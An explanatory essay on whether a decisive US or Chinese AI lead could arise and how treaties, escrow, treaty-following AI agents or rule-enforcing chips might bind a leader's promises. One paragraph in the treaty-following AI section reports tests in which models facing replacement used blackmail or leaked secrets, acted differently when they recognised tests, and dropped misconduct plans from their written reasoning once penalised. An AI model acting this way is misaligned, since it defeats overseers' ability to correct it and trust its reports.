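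The gap in hacking ability, which could matter more in a conflict, has also narrowed. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a British government estimate that recent downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in July, was significantly below the latest leading models. The China specialist Samm Sacks calls the overall American lead "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep secret, so the real gap could be larger.

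Eighteen years is 27 times as long as eight months, but an eight-month lead can still last if the rival never closes the gap. That rival can punish the leader only if slightly older AI is good enough to do so. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might be decisive against countries with today's systems but not against one that is only slightly behind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the opposite view from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who says that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI rapidly improves itself.

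The American advantage in computing power is much larger. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, as the Chinese company Huawei in 2026, and this lead should shrink to 11 times by 2028. But Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, and that advantage should grow to nine times. Multiplying the two figures gives a gap in computing power of roughly 200 to 1 now and 100 to 1 in 2028. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 by early 2028.

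A gap of 200 to 1 in chip output has so far produced a lead of only months in models, partly because Chinese developers also use foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will prefer foreign chips for at least the next few years because Chinese chips come with less reliable software. The lead therefore depends partly on American export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

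The United States also depends on foreign companies for chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their smallest features. South Korean companies supply much of the memory. The three governments could in theory threaten to stop supplies if the United States broke a promise. But ASML's machines contain American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection, so all three would have a lot to lose. TSMC has also begun making advanced chips in Arizona. American dependence on these suppliers probably gives their governments some influence for several years, but less than one would expect from their companies' market share.

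A rival could also steal the leader's models. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level scale of cybersecurity in which only level five would protect a company against a determined effort by a powerful state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

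The United States could be far ahead in AI and still be unable to defeat Russia or China, because either could destroy American cities in return. Katzke and Futerman accept that a decisive advantage requires a way to stop this retaliation. People who think AI could do this expect it to invent new weapons or disable a rival's forces through cyberattacks.

Suppose a rival has about 600 warheads, as China does, and the leading state's AI cuts each warhead's chance of reaching a city to 1 in 1,000. If these chances are independent, there is still a 45 per cent chance that at least one gets through. Few governments would accept that risk to gain territory or better terms in a negotiation. Patell and Guest similarly note that the leading state would have to meet several demanding technical conditions to reduce the expected harm to a tolerable level.

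The chances would not be independent if one failure could stop every launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI could threaten nuclear command systems, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. But the leader could never fully test such an attack beforehand. Its rival might also let machines order a launch, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. That would make retaliation harder to prevent and accidental war more likely.

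Time may favour the attacker. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that governments usually take very long to modify their nuclear forces, so they might not keep up if AI greatly accelerated science. It also argues that constant innovation could probably preserve a state's ability to respond, at the risk of an arms race. On present evidence, an AI lead of a few months seems unlikely to defeat a large nuclear arsenal. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a lead too small to overcome Russia could still leave them defenceless unless a nuclear power protected them.

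### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent for a decisive AI lead is the period from 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not attack the Soviet Union or force it to abandon its own bomb project. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States and its allies supplied the city by air instead of fighting their way in.

This restraint is weak evidence that the UN Charter constrained the United States. The country had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. The nuclear monopoly was therefore not a decisive lead. It also ended sooner than many Americans expected. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four.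 A government deciding whether to keep a promise must rely on an estimate of how long its lead will last, and that estimate may be badly wrong.

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly if other countries accepted international control. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would dispose of its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the weapons first, and it refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved the Baruch Plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition prevented it from taking effect.

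Each side had reason to fear going first. If the Soviet Union admitted inspectors, the United States could learn where Soviet factories were and then keep its own bombs. If the United States destroyed its bombs, the Soviet Union could continue its own project in secret. A treaty could set the order of these steps, but it couldn't make either side trust the other to complete them.

An AI lead would differ from the nuclear monopoly in ways that could make it more dangerous. Unlike a bomb, AI could help design its successor, run factories and replace officials who refuse orders. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that AI is a general-purpose technology, although many scholars still find the nuclear comparison useful for thinking about strategy. The American government owned its bombs and could offer to give them up, whereas private companies own the leading American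 models. Hiroshima showed what the bomb could do, but a government might not find out whether its AI lead was decisive until it tried to use that lead.

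## Proposals to make an AI leader's promises binding in advance

Nobody yet knows whether the United States or China will gain a decisive AI lead, or whether any state can, and this uncertainty could help the two reach a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that each could promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it is the first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They argue that a state should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them.

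The argument depends on extra power being worth less to a state the more it already has. If a share s of the world's power and resources is worth √s, a guaranteed 20 per cent is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth only 0.20. If value rose in proportion to the share, both would be worth 0.20 and the state would have no reason to prefer the deal.

Under this square-root rule, a state whose chance of winning is p gains from any guaranteed share above p². If the United States has an 80 per cent chance and China a 20 per cent chance, the United States needs a share of at least 64 per cent and China at least 4 per cent, which leaves 32 per cent to bargain over. If the American chance rises to 95 per cent, less than 10 per cent is left. Once the United States has won, it holds everything, which it values at 1, and giving up 20 per cent would reduce that value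 to √0.8, or about 0.89.

Both governments therefore have an incentive to sign the bargain, but the winner has no incentive to comply. A treaty could make the promise legally binding, but the loser would still need some way to enforce it. Some leaders might also refuse to sign. People are usually cautious about gambling with their incomes, but a leader who wants dominance for its own sake may prefer the gamble.

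### Why costly gestures may not reassure a rival

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not "trample" them, their term for using a decisive lead to threaten a rival's survival. They describe two difficulties, the power-shift problem and the type-shift problem. The power-shift problem is that a state's present conduct may be a poor guide to how it will act once it is far stronger, and the penalties it fears now may no longer deter it. Losing $500 billion would alarm any government today, but might not matter much to one whose economy AI had multiplied. The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change, either because new leaders take over or because the power tempts existing leaders.

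Governments often try to prove their intentions by spending money, either at once, as when they mobilise troops (a sunk cost), or over time, as when they maintain a base abroad (instalment costs). Neither method works here, because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one if its rivals leave it alone.

Suppose the leading state would lose 20 in a preventive war. A restrained state wants only to avoid that war, so it would give up as much as 20 to look harmless. An aggressive state also expects to gain 50 by attacking its rival later, so it would give up as much as 70. The restrained state would refuse any sacrifice that the aggressive state would refuse, so the rival learns nothing from seeing the leader make one. Spreading the sacrifice over instalments doesn't help, since the state owes them whether or not it attacks.

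A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise could work, but in this example it would have to be at least 50. Disapproval from voters and foreign governments would probably fall short of that, so Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could increase the political penalty by giving Congress more say over first strikes and more information about covert operations and secret weapons. These measures rest on domestic law and political incentives, and they can be worded too narrowly. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it could have missed a short attack by machines. New rules for AI-designed weapons might also convince rivals that such weapons were about to appear.

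### Deposits and weapons that cannot attack

Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would place valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it attacked a rival, so the penalty for breaking its promise would be a material loss rather than disapproval. If it got the assets back on a fixed date, it could wait and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping AI chips abroad indefinitely and letting the United States use them remotely. The host country could destroy the chips as soon as an attack began, so to keep them the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

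Escrow relies on incentives, and nobody knows how large the deposit should be. A deposit of chips worth 60 would deter the leader from an attack that gains it 50, but not if AI had since made chips so cheap that the deposit was worth only 10. The host would also have to be brave enough to destroy the chips.

Patell and Guest also consider systems that would automatically lock or destroy a state's own assets if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. But that procedure applied to Iran, which had no veto. A false alarm in an automatic military system could also leave a country defenceless.

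The most ambitious proposals, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would make a state physically unable to break its promises. The United States might build AI that could not design certain weapons, or that would refuse to do so even if ordered. It might also build weapons that work only after an enemy attacks. A missile that disables itself on crossing a border would be simpler, because it only has to detect its location, whereas a staged attack could activate a weapon that has to detect aggression.

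Patell and Guest find serious problems with all of these guarantees. AI that is good at ordinary research could still produce inventions with military uses. A guarantee about one system would also have to cover any successor it helped to build. If engineers made the restrictions impossible to remove, they might be unable to correct a dangerous flaw. A rival would also need to know that the United States had no secret, unrestricted systems.

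Patell and Guest conclude that it would be difficult to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive lead, though a combination of policies and technical breakthroughs might do it. They are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which the rival is unsure. In their model, a rival refrains from preventive war if the chance that the leader tramples it, multiplied by the harm that would cause, is no greater than the losses from fighting now.

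Suppose trampling would do the rival 100 units of harm and war would do it 20, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 per cent. It sees a 60 per cent chance that a decisive lead is possible, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would use it for trampling. Multiplied together, these give about 25 per cent, so the rival attacks. If American measures lower the chance that the United States would use its lead for trampling to 40 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 17 per cent and the rival waits. But if the rival had been certain that the United States would get a decisive lead, the same measures would have lowered the overall chance only to 40 per cent, and it would still have attacked.

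### AI agents that refuse to break treaties

A government that replaces officials with AI agents loses people who might refuse an illegal order. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. The paper proposes agents that follow a state's instructions unless this would breach a designated treaty.

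Suppose a treaty bans cyberattacks on power grids, and a ministry tells an AI agent to find weak points in a neighbour's grid. The agent checks both the goal and the steps of its plan for breaches. It finds the relevant article and considers whether "attack" includes preparing for one. If the text is unclear, it may consult other international law or the rulings of a tribunal set up by the treaty. It then estimates the chance that the search would breach the treaty. If its estimate is 30 per cent and the treaty allows only a 5 per cent risk, it refuses and may suggest another plan.

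Each state's own agents would interpret the treaty first, normally under the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. These rules start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and also consider how the members have applied it. A ministry would probably want its agent to choose a convenient reading that a lawyer could defend, even if a neutral judge would choose another. To prevent this, the members could write their own rules of interpretation and give a tribunal the final decision. Maas and Olasunkanmi want final authority to stay with independent human experts.

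A state could also try to mislead the agents by spreading false evidence of how governments apply the treaty. Studies from 2025 found that a pro-Russian network called Pravda was publishing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false stories at least a third of the time. Agents that relied only on an authenticated archive would be harder to mislead.

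If an agent breached the treaty anyway, the state that deployed it should be responsible, but existing law leaves some doubt. Under the International Law Commission's commentary on state responsibility, an act of a state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Maas and Olasunkanmi think the law can already cover these agents, because they depend completely on the state's computers and instructions. They still want the treaty to say so expressly. Otherwise, an agent skilled in law might conclude that the treaty binds states but not software.

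To verify the system, a rival could read the agents' written instructions and help test them on thousands of invented orders. The rival would then need proof that the government was using the tested versions. As Patell and Guest note, anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. The government could also run undisclosed agents. Treaty-following AI takes its rules from law, but it makes defection physically difficult only if something stops the state from retraining or replacing the agents.

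The agents might also break the rules without the government's involvement. In tests that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, leading models facing replacement sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets, often despite direct orders not to. Some models behaved differently when they recognised that they were being tested. When researchers penalised a model for openly planning misconduct, it learned to leave the plan out of its written reasoning.

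Models seem to be better at legal argument than at obedience. Anonymous AI-written submissions to a leading international law competition in 2025 received average to superior marks, with a few nearly perfect. But the law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe the method for identifying customary law and then fail to use it. These results come from models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well reason better. That alone would not make them more trustworthy, because a more legally skilled agent could also invent excuses that its supervisors would not see through.

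### Rules built into chips

A government would find it harder to remove rules built into its chips than rules trained into a model. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, describe putting a security processor beside each AI chip, inside a casing that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could prove certain facts about how the owner used the chip, such as the size of a training run, without revealing the model. It could also block computations that break agreed rules.

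Chips that only provide proof would let a state stop cooperating at any time, though its rivals would notice and could do the same. Chips that enforce rules would accept changes only if all or most of the member states signed them cryptographically. A state that left the treaty would still have restricted chips and would have to manufacture new ones, which would give others time to respond.

Rivals would first have to trust the devices. They could design them together, or each could make the casings for the other's chips. Inspectors could also take some devices apart. If they examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices.

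Unlike verification, enforcement carries the risk that one state could secretly find a way to unlock its chips and race ahead while its rivals' chips stayed locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, provided it dealt with the main dangers.

They argue that fear of catastrophe could keep states in such an agreement, and calculate that even a 10 per cent risk might be enough if defecting first gave a state no more than a 75 per cent chance of winning the race. To illustrate, suppose the present balance of power is worth 1, victory 1.5, defeat 0 and catastrophe −1. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state with a 75 per cent chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided expects 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1, or about 0.91, from defecting. This is less than 1, so it stays in the agreement. If a large lead raises its chance of winning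 to 95 per cent, defecting is worth about 1.18, so it leaves. The agreement is therefore least likely to hold the state it most needs to restrain, unless the chips themselves prevent that state from racing.

The leader and its rivals would want different guarantees. The rivals would want to preserve the balance of power, for example through limits on computing or shared access to the best models. The leader would rather promise only that its AI would not threaten other states' security, including their nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie warn that if the rivals accepted this, they might be too weak to demand more by the time someone invented an unforeseen weapon.

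Of these proposals, chips that enforce rules come closest to making defection physically impossible. But they restrain only the computers that contain them, so states would have to account for large stocks of older chips and watch for secret factories. Patell and Guest write that the technology might still take several years to develop.

### Draft limits on AI and their exit terms

Finke imagines a cap on computing power that follows a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues and would rely on legal obligation and reputation. Such a cap is easier to check than a limit on what AI can do, but models would keep improving under it as researchers found better methods.

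Members would ordinarily respond to a breach with sanctions or a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. Some proposals would also give members keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any member could physically halt development by withholding its key. Finke does not assume that states would build such a system.

The drafters must also decide when the limits should end. Finke examined eight earlier agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had served its purpose. Scher and colleagues propose several such conditions for AI, including a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligent AI work, strong safeguards against misuse, and a single, internationally monitored development project.

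Finke would instead keep the first phase of the agreement in force for five years while a new organisation worked out when members could safely raise the cap. Members would have to approve the organisation's conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. Requiring approval protects members from rules they never accepted, but a leader that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to run out.

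It could also leave sooner by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Most treaties in one sample of 86 require longer notice. Finke includes this clause mainly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, and would leave it out if no such country existed. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has a stricter clause, which requires twelve months' notice and keeps a departing member bound while it is in an armed conflict. No state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty.
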